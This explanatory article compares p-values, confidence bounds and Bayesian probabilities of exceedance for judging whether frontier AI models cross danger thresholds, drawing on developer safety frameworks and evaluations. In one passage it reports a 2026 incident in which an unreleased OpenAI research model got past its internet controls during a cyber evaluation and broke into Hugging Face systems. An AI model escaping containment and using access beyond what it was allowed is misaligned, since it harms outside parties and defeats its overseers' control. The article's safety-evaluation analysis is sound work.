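# Reporting the probability that an AI model exceeds a danger threshold, instead of a p-value

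## What is being decided, and what would each kind of summary tell the person deciding?

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before release. Testers might send a model several hundred requests for help with a chemical weapon and count how often it complies, or give it a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The count is only a sample, and testing the same model again would probably give a somewhat different result, but somebody at the company has to use it to decide whether the model is on the acceptable side of a limit. The most familiar statistical aids for such decisions are the significance test, which produces a p-value, and the confidence interval. Another approach, from Bayesian statistics, is to express the uncertainty as a probability that the model's true rate of harm is above the limit.

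The decision is usually whether to release a model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that much of the danger from advanced AI could come from a few such "go/no-go decisions", and that a company which goes ahead necessarily accepts some risk. Testing first gives the company a chance to add safeguards before the public can use the model. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies, and nine of them had set conditions for halting a planned release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR. xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, requires evaluations before public release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose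 AI asks signatories for measurable tiers of risk.

In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model that the company judged to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards. In making this kind of judgment, a company can err by releasing a model that is over the threshold or by spending weeks holding back one that is under it.

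### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and limits on a harm rate

Developers and regulators use "threshold" for different things. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Most developers write these thresholds in words. Anthropic's policy, in the version quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sets one at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

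A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of real-world harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Other industries have long used them. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A similar threshold for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

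Risk is what ultimately matters to the public. Capability is an imperfect stand-in for it, because harm also depends on how many malicious people have access to the model, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Even so, Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. Capabilities are easier to evaluate, and in the researchers' view, estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to determine a decision.

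A limit on a harm rate is narrower than either. The harm rate is the share of trials in which a model produces the harmful output or completes the dangerous task, under a stated test procedure and scoring rule. Testers can count trials, so statistical methods apply to it directly. Before applying those methods to a capability threshold written in words, somebody must argue that a model which completes, say, half of a set of laboratory-planning tasks would "significantly help" a novice. An uplift trial measures that ability more directly by comparing people who have AI help with people who do not on a task relevant to harm, but inferring real-world risk from the result still requires a separate argument. A harm rate can also be low either because the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or because it has the knowledge and refuses to answer.

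### A harm rate belongs to a test as well as to a model

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone. The observed rate also depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the type of threat testers have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

Elicitation means the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A tester who tries many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) will usually find a higher rate of harmful answers than one who asks each question once and plainly. A stricter scorer, who flags borderline answers as harmful, will also report a higher rate. The rate also depends on the choice of prompts, so a rate measured on one set of requests may not hold for the requests that real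 users send.

The unit of counting can also change the figure. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, whose model card reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of harmful responses. So a little over 1 per cent of prompts drew at least one harmful response, but the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would meet, remains unknown. A limit of "1 in 20" has no definite meaning until the developer has fixed the prompts, the elicitation, the unit and the scoring rule, preferably before anyone has seen a result.

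### An invented test: 6 answers to 200 restricted requests

Suppose a developer has set a limit of 1 answer in 20 restricted requests, which are requests for dangerous information that the model should refuse. The test is invented, but the limit resembles one that xAI (2025) published for its own models. Testers draw 200 requests at random from a large pool, send each one once, and use a fixed rule to score each reply as an answer or a refusal. The model answers 6 of the 200. The example assumes the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the outcome of another.

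Six in 200 is 3 per cent, which is under the 5 per cent limit. But a model exactly at the limit would give 10 such answers on average, and by luck it would sometimes give only 6. The person who has to approve the release therefore needs some indication of how far to trust the observed rate.

A significance test begins with a hypothesis, in this case that the harm rate is 1 in 20 or more. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those seen, if the hypothesis were true. "Extreme" here means few answers, and the statistician does the sum for a rate of exactly 1 in 20, since that is the version of the hypothesis most compatible with so few. With *p* standing for the result, the person deciding would read:

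If the model's harm rate were exactly 1 in 20, a test like this one would produce six or fewer harmful answers with probability *p*.

If *p* is at or below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the developer rejects the hypothesis and treats the model as under the limit. The developer could also have tested the opposite hypothesis, that the rate is 1 in 20 or less. Six answers would then give a large p-value, and the report might state that the test found "no significant evidence" of a breach. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading a large p-value as support for the tested hypothesis, because the same data may fit many other hypotheses just as well. A test of only three requests, all refused, would also find no significant evidence of a breach.

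An upper confidence bound is a figure that comes from a rule with a known record of success. Over repeated tests, the rule gives a figure above the true rate at least a stated share of the time, commonly 95 per cent. Writing *u* for the bound, the sentence would be:

> "Our upper bound on the harm rate is *u*, and the method behind it gives a bound above the true rate in at least 95 per cent of tests."

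The person deciding can then compare *u* with 1 in 20. This is more convenient than a p-value in one respect, because *u* is itself a harm rate, and a colleague who would prefer a limit of 1 in 50 can compare the same figure with that. But the 95 per cent describes the method. Greenland and colleagues recount that Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals, repeatedly stressed that this percentage is a property of a long sequence of intervals, not of any single one.

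The Bayesian summary requires one more ingredient. A prior is a probability distribution for the harm rate before the test data count: it spreads a total probability of 1 over all the rates that the model might have, with more on those that seem more plausible. Combining the prior with the test data gives the posterior, which is a distribution of the same kind after the test. The probability of exceedance is the part of the posterior that lies above the threshold. Writing *q* for it, the person deciding would read:

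> "Given our prior and the six answers in 200, the probability that the harm rate is above 1 in 20 is *q*."

Researchers already calculate posteriors of this type for language models. In one example from *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), an AI agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions in a single run. The agent looked less reliable under the posterior, where the most probable number of questions with an underlying pass rate above 0.9 was only six.

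### Why readers take a p-value for something else

A busy reader will very easily take a p-value of 0.04 to mean that the model has a 4 per cent chance of being over the limit. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, rules this reading out. A p-value describes how the data relate to a hypothesis, and it is calculated by assuming that the hypothesis is true, so it cannot also be the probability that the hypothesis is true.

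The two summaries differ in whether they can reflect other evidence. Suppose the developer's last thirty models, all built in much the same way, had been well over the limit. Most people would want more reassurance about the new model than if all thirty had been well under it. The p-value for 6 answers in 200 is the same in both cases, but the probability of exceedance differs, provided the developer's prior takes the earlier models into account.

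The misreading is common even among specialists. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians. In one study, only 12.5 per cent of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions, on whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis a probability. People also misread confidence intervals. When a Dutch study put six false statements about an interval to 562 students and researchers, about 2 per cent recognised all six as false, although other researchers have since criticised that questionnaire. The reviewed studies differed too much for their results to be pooled, but they are good evidence that people want a probability for the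 hypothesis and think they have been given one. Because the studies concerned p-values and confidence intervals, not posterior probabilities, they don't show whether the same people would read *q* correctly and remember that it depends on a prior.

### The proposal, and the choices on which it depends

The proposal is to report *q* instead of *p* for a range of thresholds. Plotting *q* against the threshold gives an acceptability curve, which health economists use to assess whether a treatment is worth its cost. For the invented test, the horizontal axis might run from a threshold of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the height of the curve at each point would be the probability that the model's harm rate exceeds that threshold. The curve falls from left to right because the rate is less likely to exceed a higher threshold. A regulator who thought 1 in 20 too lenient could read off the probability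 for 1 in 50 without asking for a new analysis.

The value of such a curve depends first on the prior. Wasserstein and Lazar list Bayesian methods among the alternatives to p-values that may address more directly whether a hypothesis is correct, but caution that all of them rely on further assumptions. A developer eager to release could choose a prior with nearly all its weight below the limit, and six answers in 200 would do little to shift it. A significance test needs no prior. If its assumptions hold and the developer follows the rule, it caps how often a model at or over the limit will pass by luck. That is a considerable advantage for a regulator who does not trust the developer's judgement.

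The choice of prior matters less as the number of trials grows. After enough independent trials, people who began with different priors will usually arrive at similar posteriors, as long as none of them had ruled out the true rate. The number of trials needed depends on the limit, because 200 trials are informative about a rate of 1 in 20 but nearly useless for a rate of 1 in 100,000. It also depends on how the testers wrote the prompts, since 200 rewordings of ten requests carry less information than 200 unrelated requests. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the related ones.

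Someone must also choose the action cut-off, the probability of exceedance *q* above which the developer must add safeguards or delay release. A sensible cut-off depends on the loss ratio, which is the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. A developer who puts that ratio at 100 should act on a much smaller probability than one who puts it at 2, and neither can learn from the 200 trials which ratio is right. Some criticism of the p-value also applies to a cut-off for *q*. Wasserstein and Lazar advise against business or policy decisions that rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, because the quality of the measurements and outside evidence also matter. That advice also applies to a developer who tests a model with careless elicitation and releases it because *q* came out just under the cut-off.

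## How do AI developers judge today whether a threshold has been crossed?

AI developers rely mostly on expert judgement. The large developers describe their capability thresholds in words, run many kinds of test, and have senior staff decide what the results mean. They often consider numerical results, and xAI for a time made two numerical criteria conditions of release. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have published no rule that uses a p-value to determine whether a model can be released. A developer that adopted the probability of exceedance would more often be replacing someone's overall impression of the evidence than a significance test.

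### OpenAI's thresholds in words

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal. Testers can count the exploits a model finds, but somebody still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and whether the test systems are as well defended as real ones.

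In August 2026, preliminary results for OpenAI's Astra model were strong enough that the company said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. By 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold. It had already paused work on the model by then, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A cautious developer has good reason to act on a possibility, but "cannot rule out" has no fixed statistical meaning. One reader might take it to mean a 5 per cent chance and another a 40 per cent chance, and a stated probability would at least show them that they disagreed.

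Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. A safety and security committee of the board oversees these decisions.

According to a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company takes a model through three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

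AI developers gather different evidence at each stage of a model's release. Before employees can use a model for ordinary work, testers check whether it gets around security restrictions, and they replay records of earlier coding sessions to see how it tends to behave. Employees then try it on real tasks, where it can access the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. The company uses what it learns to help decide whether to release the model publicly. Before public release, staff run more safety evaluations and review the monitoring alerts from internal use. For the most capable models, outside testers also take part.

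It would be hard to reduce all this evidence to a single count of harmful outputs. A p-value for one test leaves out the alerts from internal use. A Bayesian analysis could in principle include them, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give one worrying alert against, say, 200 refusals in a formal test. That would also be a judgement, although other people could inspect and dispute it.

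OpenAI's judgement has already failed seriously once. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, an unreleased research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for every model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. To apply this rule, OpenAI must still judge how capable a model is.

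OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the following month, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI would be difficult, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A probability of exceedance could be one piece of evidence in such a case.

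### When the result is not close

Sometimes the results are so clear that the statistics hardly matter. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy unaided in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it.

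With results this lopsided, a significance test and a posterior would probably lead to the same view of whether the new models can break into that network. It is harder to judge what the result implies about attacks on real networks. The designers had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, which makes the result more impressive. But nobody was defending it during the attacks, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. More runs of the same test would not show how much these conditions helped the models. The institute considered the result to support the Critical rating that OpenAI had given Astra three months earlier.

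### Numerical marks that inform a judgement

Google DeepMind uses test scores as an early warning. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels" in words, much as OpenAI does. Testers set alert thresholds on particular evaluations, low enough that a model should reach them before it reaches the critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates further and prepares a response plan, which its internal safety councils review. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but, in its view, had not reached the critical level.

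This kind of alert provides a safety margin, since crossing it requires only some extra work from the developer. It also makes sampling error less dangerous, because a model that falls just short of the alert level by chance should still be some way below the critical level. The size of that gap depends on how well the testers chose the alert level and how quickly models improve between rounds of testing.

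It was less clear whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes one piece of evidence, an uplift trial on acquiring biological weapons. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. A control group used only the internet, while other participants also used a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans for accuracy and completeness.

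The control group scored 25 per cent on average, give or take 13 percentage points. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of the two new models, scored 42 per cent, give or take 11. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, give or take 13. Anthropic divided each group's average by the control group's, which gave an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

Anthropic had estimated beforehand, from an analysis of how an attack could unfold, that an uplift of five times or more would bring significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower mark, but Anthropic considered it too close to that mark. After weighing the trial alongside its other biological evaluations, the company did not say that Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold, but decided that it could not rule this out. It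 released the model under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3.

I think the caution was reasonable on the figures alone.

The ratio depends heavily on the control group's average, which was low and uncertain. With the same score for Opus 4, the ratio would have been about 3.2, above the lower mark, if that average had been 20 per cent instead of 25, and 2.1 if it had been 30. Readers could have seen how close "too close" was from a probability that the true uplift exceeded 2.8. They still wouldn't have known whether 2.8 was the right mark, or whether someone who writes a good plan could really obtain a weapon.

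Under the policy then in force, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company revised the policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The new version gives a larger role to published risk reports, in which Anthropic considers a model's capabilities, how people might misuse it and the safeguards in place, and argues for an overall assessment of risk. This moves the company further from a rule based on a single test result.

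### xAI's two limits and their removal

xAI came closest to such a rule. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI gave two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. The first was an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted queries about biology and chemistry, from an internal benchmark that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The second was a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

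Both limits were easy to understand, but xAI stated neither a sample size nor a confidence level, and did not say whether the limits applied to the observed rate or the true one. If they applied to the observed rate, their strictness depends on the sample size. Suppose a model really answers 1 restricted query in 10, twice the limit. In a test of 20 independent queries, it would pass only if it answered none of them, which would happen about 12 per cent of the time. In a test of 1,000 queries, it would almost never pass.

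The framework also left unclear whether the answer rate described the model alone or the model with xAI's filters, which scanned conversations for certain dangerous topics and returned a brief refusal. The rate presumably covered both, since the criterion concerned the deployment of a "system". xAI did not explain why 1 in 20 was an acceptable rate, or how that rate related to the chance of an attack.

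The two limits covered only a small part of the risk assessment. The framework listed four other benchmarks for biological, chemical and cyber abilities but set no limits for them, although xAI planned to add more thresholds. For cyberattacks, the company relied on outside assessments that its models were still less capable than a human professional. It also said that the expected benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified.

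The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither number and does not mention MASK. It instead describes a broader process in which xAI staff estimate the probability and severity of each kind of harm, drawing on model evaluations, uplift studies, expert interviews, records of past incidents and other sources. They compare the result with a set of risk tiers and add "appropriate safety margins", whose size the framework does not specify. When they consider whether a model has reached a threshold, they also look at evidence such as red-teaming, in which human experts deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluations were.

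xAI does not explain the change in the framework. There are respectable reasons for it. A fixed limit on one benchmark can go out of date, and a developer can train a model to do well on the benchmark without making it much safer elsewhere. The June framework also covers more ground, adding harmful manipulation to the risks that the company assesses. But outsiders lost something too. Under the December framework, anyone who saw a result of 1 in 10 on restricted queries could say that xAI had missed its own target. It is much harder to show that a company has misapplied an overall judgement.

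The June framework calls for an estimate of the probability of harm in the world. The probability that a model exceeds a limit could be one input to that estimate, but xAI would first have to set a limit again.

### What the European Code of Practice asks for

xAI modelled much of the June framework on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared in July 2025. OpenAI has responded to the Code as well. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the Code and California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. As OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains, the process applies to models that the company has released and, for some risks, to models that it uses only internally.

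Under the Code, signatories should evaluate their models with scientific and technical rigour, which comprises internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test itself and does not come from a flaw in the method, such as too small a sample. It is externally valid if it also holds outside the test, and reproducible if somebody else could repeat the work and get a similar answer. The Code sets no p-value cut-off or standard confidence level, so a developer could satisfy it with either a frequentist or a Bayesian analysis.

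The Code is similarly flexible about estimates of risk. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be quantitative or qualitative, and they may express it as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Either a full posterior or a rating of "moderate" would be acceptable. This flexibility makes sense for risks that nobody knows how to quantify well, but it means the Code alone will not push developers towards reporting the probability that a model exceeds a threshold.

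The Code is stricter about safety margins. When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin that allows for the limits of its assessment. For instance, testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or the model may become more capable after the test as people find better ways to use it. Neither an upper confidence bound nor a posterior automatically covers these problems, because both usually describe only the uncertainty from a limited number of trials. A developer that used either one as its whole safety margin would leave out much of what the margin is meant to cover. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

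### What outsiders can check

Whichever summary a developer uses, other people need the underlying counts to check it. In July 2026 Kaur reported a preliminary review of nine public documents about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models. Only one measured outcome in these documents came with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents gave enough information to work out how far related trials had repeated one another.

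The nine documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so they don't show what developers disclose now. Kaur also looked only for rates of harmful output, and a card can contain many other useful numbers, as the Claude Opus 4 card does. To close the gap, Kaur proposes that developers report, for each category of harm, what they counted as a trial, how many trials they ran, how many produced harm and how many responses they drew from each prompt. This would take little extra work, because developers already have these figures when they finish a test.

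Kaur's other requests would take more thought. One is for a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If the testers often fail to bring out the ability in that model, their failure to find it in a new one is weak evidence of safety. According to Kaur, developers routinely build models for this purpose but almost never publish how often the test detects the ability in them. Kaur also asks developers to state the loss ratio and the prior odds behind their standard of evidence, which would make public two judgements that a release decision already involves. The plain counts matter most, however, because outside readers cannot calculate a p-value or a probability of exceedance without them.

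## What can a significance test establish about a dangerous capability?

The same counts give different p-values depending on whether the tester presumes that the model is safe and looks for evidence of danger, or the reverse. In the invented test, six harmful answers to 200 requests give a p-value of about 0.94 if the tester presumes safety and about 0.12 if the tester presumes danger. Neither is below 0.05, so the test does not show whether the model is over or under the limit of 1 in 20.

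### Two p-values from one result

Both calculations start from a model whose harm rate is exactly 1 in 20. If the trials are independent, the probability that such a model gives exactly *k* harmful answers to 200 requests is

C(200, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(200 − *k*)

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of 200. Adding up the results for zero to five harmful answers gives 0.062. The probability of exactly six is another 0.061.

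Suppose the tester presumes that the rate is at most 1 in 20. A large number of harmful answers would count against this, so the p-value is the probability of six or more, which is 1 − 0.062, or about 0.94. A model with a rate of exactly 1 in 20 would nearly always give at least six harmful answers, so the result is no evidence that the rate is higher.

Now suppose the tester presumes that the rate is at least 1 in 20. A low number of harmful answers would be evidence against this, so the p-value is the probability that a model with a rate of exactly 1 in 20 would give six or fewer, which is about 0.12. That is too high for the tester to rule out a rate of at least 1 in 20 at the usual cut-off.

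| | Safety presumed | Danger presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis under test | Rate is at most 1 in 20 | Rate is at least 1 in 20 |
| p-value for 6 in 200 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| Harmful answers needed to reject it at 0.05 | 16 or more | 4 or fewer |
| Conclusion on rejecting it | Model is over the limit | Model is under the limit |
| Likely cost of a test that is too small | Missed danger | Needless delay |

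If the model gives 5 to 15 harmful answers, the developer could truthfully report either "no significant evidence of danger" or "no significant evidence of safety". A developer whose policy is to release unless the test shows danger would release the model after any of these results, while one whose policy is to wait until the test shows safety would delay it.

### When a test finds nothing

The power of a test is the probability that it will reject the presumed hypothesis when that hypothesis is false by a given amount. If a model's true rate of answering restricted requests is 1 in 10, twice the limit, a tester who presumes safety would detect the problem about 86 per cent of the time with 200 requests. With 20 requests, the tester would need at least four harmful answers to reject safety, which this model would give only about 13 per cent of the time. A developer who presumes safety is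 therefore less likely to find a problem if it tests less. Presuming danger removes this advantage of testing less, because even 20 refusals out of 20 would give a p-value of 0.36, which is too high to reject danger.

Medical statisticians have long warned against treating a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) considered this mistake a far greater problem than treating every significant result as medically important. In *A review of high impact journals*, Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) found that misinterpretation of non-significant results from randomised trials was still common.

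Samples that seem large can have low power too. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared how six models with access to software tools behaved under three kinds of instruction, using about 252 trials for each model under each kind. A difference had to be at least 10 to 13 percentage points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so smaller differences could well have been missed.

### Corrections for many tests

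A developer who runs many tests will get some significant results by luck. If twenty safe models were exactly at their limits, a cut-off of 0.05 would produce about one false alarm. The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. Under the Bonferroni correction, a developer who runs five tests divides 0.05 by five and counts a result as significant only if its p-value is at or below 0.01.

If the tester has presumed that the model is safe, the correction reduces false alarms but makes danger harder to detect. In the invented test, it raises the number of harmful answers needed for an alarm from 16 to 19. A model with a true harm rate of 8 per cent would trigger the alarm a little over half the time without the correction, but only about a quarter of the time with it.

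This problem led to a dispute over OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI gave 50 biology experts and 50 students five research tasks relevant to making a biological weapon. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to the model raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI tested each task and each measure separately for both groups, and after a Bonferroni correction none of the differences was significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

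The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was inappropriate because the study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. Others made a similar objection, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But choosing the most important measure after seeing the data is risky, since a researcher could just as easily choose one that made the model look harmless. According to *multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), a guideline for drug trials, researchers may not need a correction if they name their primary measure in advance and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

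OpenAI pointed out that standard methods aim to prevent false positives, while in tests of dangerous capabilities a false negative may be much worse. That is a good reason to start from the null hypothesis that the model is dangerous. A false positive then means declaring a dangerous model safe, and a Bonferroni correction makes that error rarer. With five tests, the correction would lower the maximum number of harmful answers a model could give and still pass from four to three.

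### Presuming danger

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give the most developed version of this approach for AI in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 conference paper. They argue that evaluators readily show that a model can do something dangerous but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot. They count a model as unable if it succeeds less often than some safety threshold, even if it sometimes succeeds. The tester runs independent trials, counts the successes and checks whether there are few enough to reject the hypothesis that the true success rate is at or above the threshold.

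Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests for this purpose, in which the probabilities come directly from the formula for independent trials, without an approximation that may fail when harmful answers are rare. They also derive power curves, which plot how often a model would pass at each true rate. In the invented test, a model with a true rate of 1 per cent would give four or fewer harmful answers, and so pass, about 95 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 3 per cent would pass only 28 per cent of the time, although it is also under the limit. When it failed, its developer would have to pay for more testing or accept a delay.

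Testers can reduce the number of trials by checking the results as they come in. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential procedure gives the same guarantees with up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester keeps a running score of how much better one harm rate fits the results than another.

Suppose the tester compares harmful-answer rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 20, and allows a 5 per cent chance of each kind of error. The score starts at 1. Each refusal multiplies it by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, because a refusal is slightly more likely from the safer model. Each harmful answer multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.05, or 0.2. The model passes when the score reaches 19 and fails when it falls to 1/19.

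A model that refused every request would pass after 72 requests. Each harmful answer would add about 39 to the number needed to pass, and two harmful answers at the start would end the test in a fail. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 1 in 100 would need about 110 requests on average, compared with about 180 for a fixed-length test with the same error limits. An unlucky run could still take longer than the fixed-length test.

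The tester has to set these stopping points in advance. Someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every request and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 has many chances to get a misleading result. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) calls this p-hacking. In the paper's simulations, one of the tests designed for repeated checking had almost the same power as an ordinary fixed-length exact test.

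For developers who test several capabilities at once, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide Bonferroni corrections and corrections based on a method by the statistician R. J. Simes. Simes's method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with the Bonferroni cut-off, the second with twice that cut-off, and so on. It is less strict than Bonferroni, but it relies on assumptions about how the results of the different tests are related. In its basic form, it can also show only that at least one capability is below its threshold, which is not enough for a release decision.

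A correction for multiple testing matters most when the developer makes a separate public claim about each capability. It is unnecessary if the developer will release the model only when every capability passes an uncorrected test at 0.05. A model over its limit for hacking, for example, could be released only if it passed the hacking test, which would happen at most 5 per cent of the time.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations. Several widely cited ones had reported that a model lacked a dangerous capability, but had too little statistical power for the threshold implied by the accompanying policy claim. According to Kaur's figures, a tester who sees no harmful outputs still needs 299 independent trials to have less than a 5 per cent chance of wrongly certifying a model with a harm rate of 1 per cent. The evidence from the underpowered evaluations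 could not support the claims of safety, though this does not show that the models were dangerous.

### Equivalence tests and upper bounds

Uplift trials compare two groups instead of measuring one rate. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference between the groups is too large to ignore. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference in either direction, and then commonly runs two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the effect is above the upper margin, and the second that it is below the lower margin. If the researcher can reject both hypotheses, they can say that the true effect lies between the two margins.

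A non-inferiority test checks for a difference in only one direction. Drug researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a stated margin. It usually suits AI safety better than a test that checks both directions, because a developer wants to rule out a large increase in people's ability to do harm and has little reason to worry about a decrease.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose equivalence tests for uplift trials that find no significant effect. They also recommend planning trials with at least 95 per cent power, at the usual 0.05 cut-off, to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, for example a fivefold uplift. A trial planned around that example would miss a true fivefold uplift at most 5 per cent of the time. It could miss a smaller uplift much more often, including one of 2.8,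 the highest level at which Anthropic considered the risk acceptable when it assessed Claude Opus 4.

Vaccaro and colleagues treat missing a dangerous model as worse than raising a false alarm, which reverses the usual priorities of behavioural science. For this reason, they want researchers to publish both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. They also recommend that national AI safety institutes review each study's plan before data collection begins and keep it in a secure register, because a public register could reveal dangerous methods.

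Recruiting enough people will be hard. Some of the trials Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed had only eight or ten participants per group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies of real risk will most likely be too small for statistical significance to be reliable, and that researchers should combine the numbers with qualitative observations. If that is right, an equivalence test would usually be inconclusive. That result would at least describe the evidence accurately, but a developer would still have to decide what to do with the model.

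An upper confidence bound gives all the information in a one-sided test, and more. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. The upper end of the interval is the harm rate at which a count of harmful responses as low as the one observed would have only a small, preset probability.

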